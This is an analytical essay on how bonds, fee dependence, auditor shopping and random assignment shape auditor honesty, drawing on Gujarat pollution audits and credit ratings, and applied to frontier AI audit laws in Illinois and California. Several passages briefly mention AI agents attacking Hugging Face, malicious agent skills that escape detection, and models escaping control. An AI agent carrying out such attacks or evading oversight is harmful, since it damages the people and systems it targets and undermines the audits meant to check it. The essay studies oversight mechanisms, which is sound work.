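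The simulation ran for 600 rounds with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones. Auditors who always voted honestly increased their balances from 100 credits to about 189, while those who usually voted falsely lost everything. This is good evidence that habitual dishonesty loses credits when most auditors are honest, but it doesn't cover an auditor who stays honest until offered a large bribe. A single false vote against an honest majority would cost 1.68 credits, including the lost fee, which is as much as an auditor earns from three audits. If the system picks five of those 20 auditors at random, the malicious ones will outnumber the honest ones on about 7% of panels, although they would have less voting weight if they had already damaged their reputations.

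### Provable faults and matters of judgement

SIGIL is much stronger against tampering. It stores a digital fingerprint of each approved skill and compares it with the file that an agent is about to load. In tests, it blocked all 250 files that had changed since approval. This comparison doesn't depend on a vote that an attacker could buy. Deciding whether the original skill was malicious is harder. When Shen and colleagues built their test set, they had to discuss ambiguous cases to reach agreement. The most accurate single auditing method missed 5.7% of malicious skills, and a combination of six methods still missed 1.5%.

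Buterin makes the same distinction between a validator's contradictory signatures and a vote. The signatures prove misconduct even if the attack succeeds, but software given only the votes can't distinguish a true answer with 80% support from a false one whose supporters all took bribes.

Questions that look factual can require judgement. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran stalled over the meaning of "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Another market, with more than $60 million in trading, asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Strategy had sold 32 bitcoin by then but disclosed the sale on 1 June, so the voters had to decide which date counted.

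Polymarket tentatively plans to move new markets on 2 November 2026 to a system that can draw on Chainlink and other data sources as well as UMA, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A data feed can report the price of bitcoin but can't determine whether a peace agreement is permanent. Liu and colleagues limit their security guarantee to questions with a well-defined answer.

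Some faults in an audit of an AI model could be proved this way. Software could show that the auditor had signed two contradictory reports, or that the developer had released a different version of the model from the one the auditor tested. A bond to deter contradictory reports could be fairly small, because the chance of punishment would be high once both reports came to light. But a corrupt auditor could avoid every provable fault by running the agreed tests on the right version and then describing an alarming result as acceptable.

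A panel could ask other auditors to judge that result, but it shouldn't punish them just for disagreeing. Suppose an inspector finds a subtle defect and thinks there is a 60% chance that the rest of the panel has missed it and will approve the product. If each voter in the minority loses a $10 million bond, she expects to lose $6 million by voting against approval and $4 million by voting for it. She is better off keeping quiet about the defect, even though nobody has offered her a bribe and the other inspectors are honest.

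## Checking who chooses and pays the auditor

Even without a bribe, an inspector working alone can have a reason to keep quiet, because the maker may take its business elsewhere after a refusal. Suppose the inspector expects to make a profit of $2 million a year from auditing the maker indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, those future profits are worth $20 million today. If the inspector refuses approval and the maker leaves, the inspector loses that $20 million. If it approves the unsafe product, it has a one-in-five chance of losing its $10 million bond, an expected loss of $2 million, so the false approval leaves it $18 million better off on average.

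If L is the value today of the future fees, after costs, that a refusal would lose, the auditor gains from a false approval whenever

L > qB

The smallest bond that removes the temptation is L/q. For the inspector, that is $20 million divided by 0.2, or $100 million, which is ten times the bond it has posted. If exposure would also immediately end the maker's business with the inspector, $80 million would be enough.

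This condition leaves out the maker's own $50 million penalty, because the maker offers nothing and may not even have to mention leaving. Punishment could also be less likely than with bribery, since there is no payment to trace. If the chance of punishment fell to one in ten, the inspector would need a $200 million bond to resist.

The threat costs the maker very little, because the maker has to pay some auditor anyway, whereas a bribe comes out of its profits. The maker can also use both. In the honesty condition, lost fees work like a negative reward for refusing, so the bond needed to prevent a bribe rises from $450 million to $550 million.

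How much the inspector fears a refusal depends on how long the fees would have lasted and how easily it could replace them.

| Arrangement | Value of the fees at risk | Bond needed to resist losing them |
|---|---|---|
| The maker would stay indefinitely | $20m | $100m |
| The maker must change auditors after two more years | $3.5m | $17.4m |
| The inspector can replace the maker after one year | $1.8m | $9.1m |
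| An outside body assigns and pays the inspector | None | None |

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The maker's threat to change auditors is credible only if another auditor would be more lenient. If the law requires an approval and every auditor would refuse to give one, the maker gains nothing by switching. But one lenient auditor is enough to make the threat credible, and an auditor can win business by being lenient.

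*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such a market in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. A factory could look for an auditor who would write a favourable report, and could make the payment depend on what the report said, so auditors had a reason to become known for leniency.

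Competition also drove down fees. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Factories that disclosed a payment reported about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of the most common kind of factory, a textile factory, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements, which were of no use to a factory that had already agreed on the contents of its report.

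The written rules looked strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports and void the reports it had written for other factories. No audit firm could examine the same factory for more than three years in a row. This limit should greatly reduce the pressure to please one client, as the table shows, but an auditor known for leniency could expect work from other factories after its three years. The fees at risk therefore have to include those from every client that would avoid a strict auditor.

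A maker that shops around for an auditor can defeat the bond even if all the auditors are honest. Suppose each auditor mistakenly approves 5% of unsafe products and their errors are independent. A maker with an unsafe product that can approach ten auditors and conceal the refusals has a 40% chance of getting at least one approval. If the error rate is 40%, approaching three auditors gives it a 78% chance. Nobody forfeits a bond, because the auditor who approved the product made an honest mistake. Each new auditor gives the maker another chance, unless the maker has to disclose every auditor it approaches.

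Competition can help if customers care about accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accurate reports could charge more, even in Gujarat. They think auditors have a stronger incentive to do good work in a market with only a few large firms, but that recent American experience shows this is not enough without a regulator.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors. Their experiment covered all 473 factories subject to private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat for the audit years 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

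Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which could not audit these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

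Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where someone inventing a number would put it to avoid attention.

| | Old system | New system |
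|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle measurements in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new one. Better auditors therefore could not have been the whole reason for the improvement. Extra money alone is also unlikely to have made auditors more honest, because a firm could have used it for its work under either system.

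The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Some of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

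The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Other factories had less reason to cut their pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest report changed a factory's behaviour only when the regulator was likely to act on it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

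The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every factory under it received all of them. Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements began together. Accuracy pay began a year later, and auditors' pollution readings immediately rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. That suggests accuracy pay had its own effect, but no randomly chosen group went without it for comparison. Repeat measurements also seem to have mattered by themselves, since auditors working under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their factories.

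Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but didn't expect to be checked could keep the money or pass some of it back to the factory. Checks alone would do little if factories could choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment makes secret payments harder to arrange but doesn't rule them out.

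None of these auditors posted a bond. The highest and lowest pay for accuracy differed by only 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, although an auditor caught filing false reports could also fear losing future assignments. If most false reports came from a wish to keep clients, small penalties might have been enough once factories could no longer choose their auditors. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

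Penalties that small may not work where a client has much more to gain. The factories in the sample each had less than about $2 million invested in them. The Gujarat reform also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects could fade if the people making the repeat measurements began to collude with the auditors. If an outside body assigned and paid the inspector, the maker could no longer threaten to leave, and the bond needed would fall from $550 million to $450 million. But the maker would still gain $100 million from a false approval and could still offer a bribe to whichever inspector it got.

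### Credit ratings and the companies that pay for them

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. A company that issues debt wants a high grade, because investors will then accept a lower interest rate. Moody's, one of the main agencies, began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the grades that Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate debt issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's started charging issuers four years before S&P did, and while only Moody's charged them, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its grades rose until there was no longer any difference. A general change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why S&P caught up.

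S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for debt that was likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Issuers that paid for ratings may also have supplied better information, but that wouldn't obviously explain why only these grades rose. The small average effect suggests that S&P gave some paying customers the benefit of the doubt, rather than selling top grades to anyone who asked.

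Long relationships may have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, finds that companies that have been with an agency longer receive better grades than otherwise similar companies, but do not default less often. Investors appear to notice, since they pay less for those companies' debt than the grades suggest.

Rating agencies have replied to such criticism that leniency would be too dangerous for their reputations. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines that defence with a mathematical model, in which reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If those products become a major source of income, there is always some chance the agency will be too lax. It is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough,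 perhaps because losing some of investors' trust would then do it little harm.

The result about income is simple in the inspector's case. If the inspector has no bond and exposure would destroy its whole business, it gains from a false approval whenever the share of its profits that comes from the maker is larger than the chance of punishment, which is one in five.

As evidence for their model, Mathis and colleagues show that the three main agencies gave the top grade, AAA, to a growing proportion of securities backed by risky American mortgages in the years before the study. That fits the model, though agencies that honestly underestimated the risk of a housing crash could have done the same. Mathis and colleagues recommend what they call a platform-pays model, in which the issuer would no longer pay the agency directly.

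Other economists put less blame on who pays. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation makes ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay for them. They still expect some distortion, because an issuer can buy a rating and not reveal it, just as a maker can hide its refusals. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. An agency can then earn a fee for a rating the issuer doesn't use, but the issuer can still take its next job to another agency.

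Charging investors doesn't guarantee strict ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade debt that paid higher interest. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against debt with low ratings, so an investor looking for high returns may want a generous rating as much as the issuer does. Having the people who rely on a verdict pay the auditor therefore encourages strict audits only if a false approval would hurt those people.

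### Scholl and Freedman on a market for AI auditors

Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. He and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argue in Fortune (2026) that the companies building frontier models also decide what counts as passing a safety test, so the public can't tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. In a Fathom statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, Freedman says that AI moves faster than any law and that fixed rules won't work. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who have to answer for real-world outcomes.

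In the system described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would decide what level of safety is required, a licensed organisation would test whether a system meets it, and the developer would do neither. Participating developers would gain a trusted mark of approval and more legal certainty. An earlier Fathom proposal would license only organisations that are sufficiently independent of the industry.

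Scholl argued in 2026 that this market would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, which also had government approval. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a AAA rating for a package of loans from one agency would go to a more lenient one. A strict agency lost market share immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only about a decade later, and they were never large enough to threaten its survival. At a discount rate of 10%, a fine paid ten years late has to be about 2.6 times as large as an immediate one to deter as much.

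Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum that the government requires and to compete on speed and price. He doubts that customers would stop them. The buyer of a building wants strict fire safety because a fire could destroy their investment, but the buyer of an AI system may think a lenient verifier lets the developer concentrate on useful features. Much of the risk from an AI system falls on other people, so neither the buyer nor the developer has enough reason to insist on a strict test.

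Scholl also criticises the penalties available to verifiers. In 2023, Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic suggested a similar scheme in which a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. Scholl says Fathom's version omits this power. A verifier whose only serious penalty is to withdraw its approval would lose income each time it used that penalty.

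Fathom's main protection is the licence, since a verifier that failed to uphold the government's standards could lose it and, with it, all its clients. This threat is weaker when the verifier depends heavily on one client. If failing to uphold the standards carried a one-in-five chance of losing the licence, that risk would outweigh the loss of one developer only if that developer provided less than a fifth of the verifier's profits. A specialist in frontier AI has few possible clients, so one of them could easily provide more than that. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may come to rely too heavily on regular contracts from a single AI company.

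Random assignment would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl objects that it would also end the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests that randomly assigned verifiers could still have a reason to improve. Its auditors couldn't compete for factories, but they could earn more by being accurate. A licensing authority could similarly pay accurate verifiers more or assign them more work.

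That would require a reliable way to measure accuracy. In Gujarat, a second team could take another sample from the same outlet and compare the results. There is no equally simple way to check a judgement that a frontier model is safe enough to release. Freedman's plan to hold verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes has the same problem, because a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years.

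Fathom accepts part of the case against a free market. It says participation should not be optional where the risks are catastrophic, and it concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally than mandatory verification. It also reports that Anthropic has called for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Scholl and Fathom therefore disagree less about mandatory verification than they appear to. But a mandate only stops developers from avoiding verification altogether. As long as a developer can choose among licensed verifiers, each verifier must still weigh the fees it would lose by refusing approval against the penalties it might face for granting it.

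Fathom leaves open whether there should be a single verifier instead. A developer could not threaten to leave a verifier that had no rivals, so the verifier would have no fees at risk. But a monopoly would have less reason to improve its tests, and a developer with enough money would have only one organisation to bribe.

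## Who audits frontier AI developers, and on what terms

At the end of 2026, no American law required frontier AI developers to have an outside audit, and developers who wanted one hired their own auditors. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI and is considering compulsory testing.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the verdict decides | What a dishonest auditor loses |
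|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Whether the developer kept to the law and its own safety framework | Nothing under the Act |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Nothing directly, but a court may consider the audit if someone sues | Its state designation or its place on the register |
| California, proposals of November 2026 | Possibly the state | The developer | Whether the developer meets compulsory state standards | Its licence |

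### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires yearly audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of such companies. California and New York require them only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

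From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure.

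The framework has to cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and accident response, but the developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer with weak thresholds had complied. The auditor does not have to judge whether any particular model is safe.

A developer also doesn't need the auditor's approval to release a model. An unfavourable report could still cost it money, because Illinois's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to skipping the audit. A false report that hid a violation might save the developer a fine and some embarrassment, but it would be worth much less than a false approval would be if the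 developer needed approval to release the model.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules should prevent success fees and stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares. But the Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a consulting contract would count. It also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client, and a developer can replace a strict auditor the following year. The prospect of another contract could influence an auditor even if its current fee doesn't depend on the results.

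Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the compulsory audits begin. A trial would give developers time to fix problems, but it would also show them how strict an auditor was before they hired it for a compulsory audit. The Act requires developers to publish the reports of compulsory audits but not those of earlier trials.

Developers may have few auditors to choose from. The Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect this to narrow the field considerably at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. A shortage could strengthen auditors' position, because a developer that dismissed one might struggle to find another. But each auditor would have few possible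 clients, so losing a client could be expensive.

The Act's penalties apply only to developers. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover auditors, and Illinois has no register of auditors to remove them from. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, which at least identifies the person responsible. The Act leaves existing laws in force, so an auditor who took a bribe could still face prosecution or a lawsuit under those laws.

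### Voluntary audits in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the laws as a way to prevent AI companies from being the only ones responsible for evaluating their own technology. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer can release a model in California without hiring an auditor, so the CBS headline overstates what the laws require.

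SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". They may charge the developers they assess a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. They can't be controlled by the developer or depend on it operationally. As in Illinois, the law does not stop a developer from seeking out the most lenient qualified auditor.

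An audit benefits a developer mainly if the developer is sued. Under SB 813, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence in a case about harm caused by an AI system, but it doesn't settle the case. According to a legal guide published by Mondaq, the provision's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A favourable audit could therefore be valuable in a large case. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its AI agents. An SB 813 audit could become evidence in a similar case in the future, but the state had not yet set the criteria for designating auditors.

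AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and stricter rules on their independence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not audit a client if a financial, business or employment relationship between them would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a relationship. The auditor also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

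An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the developer they had audited. The final version forbids them only from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's work and start talks about a job there the next day, without the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

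The register covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It may not cover every technical test of a frontier model. If a developer asked an outside group to test whether its model could help make a biological weapon, the result would matter a great deal to the public, but the test might not count as an audit under AB 1405.

### What California can take from a dishonest auditor

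Under AB 1405, the agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. The auditor must first have notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. A chance to fix the problem makes sense for missing paperwork. AB 1405 sets no fine and requires no deposit. The consequences of a knowingly false report would depend heavily on how the agency used its powers and what the Attorney General could prove under other laws.

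SB 813 allows a separate penalty for designated verification organizations, which is the suspension or loss of their designation. The agency has to write procedures for this, under which it must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity. The law doesn't create liability solely because someone failed to follow one of its standards. An auditor that gave a false verdict could lose its designation and the business that came with it, but SB 813 would not make it pay anything.

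Removal from the register may also be a weaker penalty than it appears, because the people behind a removed firm might be able to register a new one. An auditor has to tell the agency its business name, qualifications, services and procedures, but the statute doesn't require it to disclose who owns it or whether its owners ran a firm that the agency removed. The agency may add regulations to close this gap.

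Accountants have more at stake because they already hold a professional licence. If a licensed accounting firm breaks AB 1405, the agency refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers. A finding against the firm could also put its ordinary accounting work at risk. In exchange, accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following those of their own profession.

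California may find it easier than Illinois to discover misconduct. Its agency must give the public a way to report an auditor, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. Illinois's Act protects people who report a developer, but has no equivalent rule against retaliation by an auditor. Dyck and colleagues found that employees are among the people most likely to expose a fraud.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and open the state's register by 1 December 2027. AB 1405 had given the agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Mondaq gives both 2027 dates for the opening, but the May deadline is for the criteria.

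The order leaves 1 January 2029 as the date when registration becomes compulsory. Until then, an auditor can work in California without registering, so removal would do some harm to its reputation but would not take away its right to audit there. Even after that date, removal in California would not automatically prevent it from auditing developers for Illinois.

### Who sees the findings

An auditor's report has little effect on a developer if nobody else can read it. In Illinois, the developer receives the report first and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow.

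Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model could help an attacker might be dangerous. But a developer that controls the redactions can also remove the details that would let another expert question the verdict. State officials have a right to request the report, but the developer can redact that version too.

The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from its offices. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they could make it harder to prove later that an auditor ignored a warning. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. The company that benefited from an auditor's corruption would therefore hold much of the evidence of it.

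AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep, for at least ten years, whatever documents are necessary to show the basis of its results. Its report must also describe any important gaps in its access and anything within the scope of the audit that it didn't assess. That would make it harder for an auditor to skip a decisive test and later claim that the test was never part of its work. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but its client, and AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish it.

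A right to publish would help an evaluator warn the public about a bad result. It would do little against a corrupt evaluator, which would publish a false result, unless evaluators also had to release enough evidence for others to check their results.

### California's proposals for compulsory testing

Newsom's order also asked state officials and outside experts to consider, by 16 November 2026, whether to change the law to make large developers host verification organizations permanently in their laboratories for periodic audits. They also had to consider independent checks of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file, and of a "kill switch" for frontier models.

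Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report proposes mandatory safety standards and licensed verification organizations, which would turn those standards into tests, assess developers continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the testing would cover training, development and deployment.

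Under the proposals, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and it would consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. Random assignment was one part of the reform that made auditors more honest in Gujarat. In California, developers might still pay the auditors assigned to them. The report also recommends funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, so it assumes that the companies would still be paying.

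Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the Fortune article with Fathom's Andrew Freedman, was one of the report's four expert advisers. State assignment of auditors would limit the competition for clients that Freedman favours.

The report also proposes letting state officials order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. A developer could challenge the order in court. An auditor's findings might contribute to a decision that cost a developer a lot of revenue. If lawmakers went further and required a favourable verdict from an auditor before every release, California would have a deployment gate.

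None of this has legal force until the legislature acts. CalMatters reports that lawmakers could introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal plans and company promises

The federal government has no equivalent requirement. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom supports, is a bill, and the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement that Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Newsom compared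 leaving regulation to the companies with "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The agreement is not legally enforceable, so it cannot by itself be used to punish a company that ignores its auditor or an auditor that lies.

Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's Act if state officials find the rule's requirements equivalent or stricter. The federal rule would have to require independent audits too, so a voluntary accord would not obviously qualify.

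Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators a place inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An evaluator who is present while a company trains and changes a model should notice more than one who arrives for a few days before its release, but may also find it harder to criticise people they work beside. If the arrangement is voluntary, a developer that disliked the criticism might be able to end the evaluator's access, which is one reason to ask, as Newsom's order does, whether the law should require such access.

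### Evaluators that don't depend on fees

An evaluator can depend on developers even if it doesn't take their money. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has roughly $71 million in funding commitments. It refused payment from OpenAI for reviewing a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Refusing the fee removed one obvious reason for METR to be lenient.

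METR still needs developers to cooperate. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The testimony is good evidence of that pressure, since an evaluator has little reason to exaggerate its own vulnerability, but it doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding.

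Developers can also influence an evaluation by limiting time and access. SecureBio had four days to test OpenAI's Astra, and donations would not have given it more. A legal right to sufficient access would do more to protect an evaluator in that position. Illinois's Act gives its auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work.

The Illinois and California laws only prevent an auditor's fee from varying with the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to depend less on their clients' fees. California's November report comes closer to their position, with its revocable licences and possible state assignment of auditors.

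### Whether any frontier auditor posts a bond

No auditor of a frontier AI developer is publicly known to have posted money that it would forfeit for a corrupt verdict. Neither Illinois nor California requires such a bond. METR's funding commitments pay for its work, and no outside judge can take them if a verdict proves false, so they are not a bond. Donors who lost confidence in METR could stop giving, but that is a risk to its reputation and future income rather than to money it has posted.

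A private contract might contain an undisclosed bond. Such a bond could deter the auditor, but it would give customers and regulators no reason to trust the verdict, because they wouldn't know it existed. California might be the first state to introduce a public bond. SB 813 sets only minimum considerations for designating a verification organization, so the agency may have room to ask for a bond when it publishes its criteria in 2027.

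## Working out the threshold for a frontier deployment

The size of bond a frontier auditor needs depends on whether it publishes an evaluation, checks the developer's legal compliance once a year, or controls releases through a deployment gate. A false approval is probably worth millions of dollars to a developer that can release the model anyway, but it could be worth billions if the developer needs approval to release it.

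The sums below are only illustrative. They use the inspector's one-in-five chance of punishment, although nobody has measured that chance for AI auditors. They also assume at first that a developer caught corrupting its auditor would lose almost nothing. Under these assumptions, the honesty condition requires a bond five times the developer's gain.

### Verdicts that can't stop a release

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus describes how it decides whether to release a model. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough. An outside evaluator can criticise such a decision but can't overrule it.

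Criticism can still cost a developer sales. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over 12 months. If a critical evaluation would drive away one $10 million customer for a year, suppressing it would save $10 million in sales, and a $50 million bond would be enough. If it would drive away ten such customers, the bond would have to be $500 million.

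Investors might react too, but general warnings don't seem to frighten them much. Anthropic's prospectus had 93 pages on risks, including threats to humanity, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Yet the shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. But investors had heard most of those warnings before, and an independent finding about a particular model might worry them more.

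The gain from a false report is easier to estimate for a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Suppose the report hides five violations that would otherwise bring the maximum fines. The developer saves $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four, or $13 million in total, so a $65 million bond would be enough. The gain would be larger if correcting the violations were expensive, and smaller if the state were likely to find them on its own.

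### What a delay would cost under a gate

If an auditor refuses to approve a model under a gate, the developer has to repair it and try again. Meanwhile, the developer can keep selling its older models, so it loses only the sales that depend on the new one. A false approval would therefore gain it the profit on those sales and save it the cost of the repair. The estimates below leave out the repair cost.

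A reasonable round figure for a leading developer's revenue is $70 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and $81 billion a month later. Anthropic's actual sales from July to September were $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which is about $68 billion a year. Anthropic disclosed these numbers to investors as part of its share sale, so they are more reliable than most figures about AI companies.

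A run rate of $70 billion would be too high for OpenAI. The company had indicated a figure close to that for September, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the higher figure mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, including the roughly 16% it pays those companies, whereas OpenAI leaves such sales out. OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Using $50 billion would lower every gain and bond calculated below by about 29%, while using Anthropic's October figure would raise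 them by 16%.

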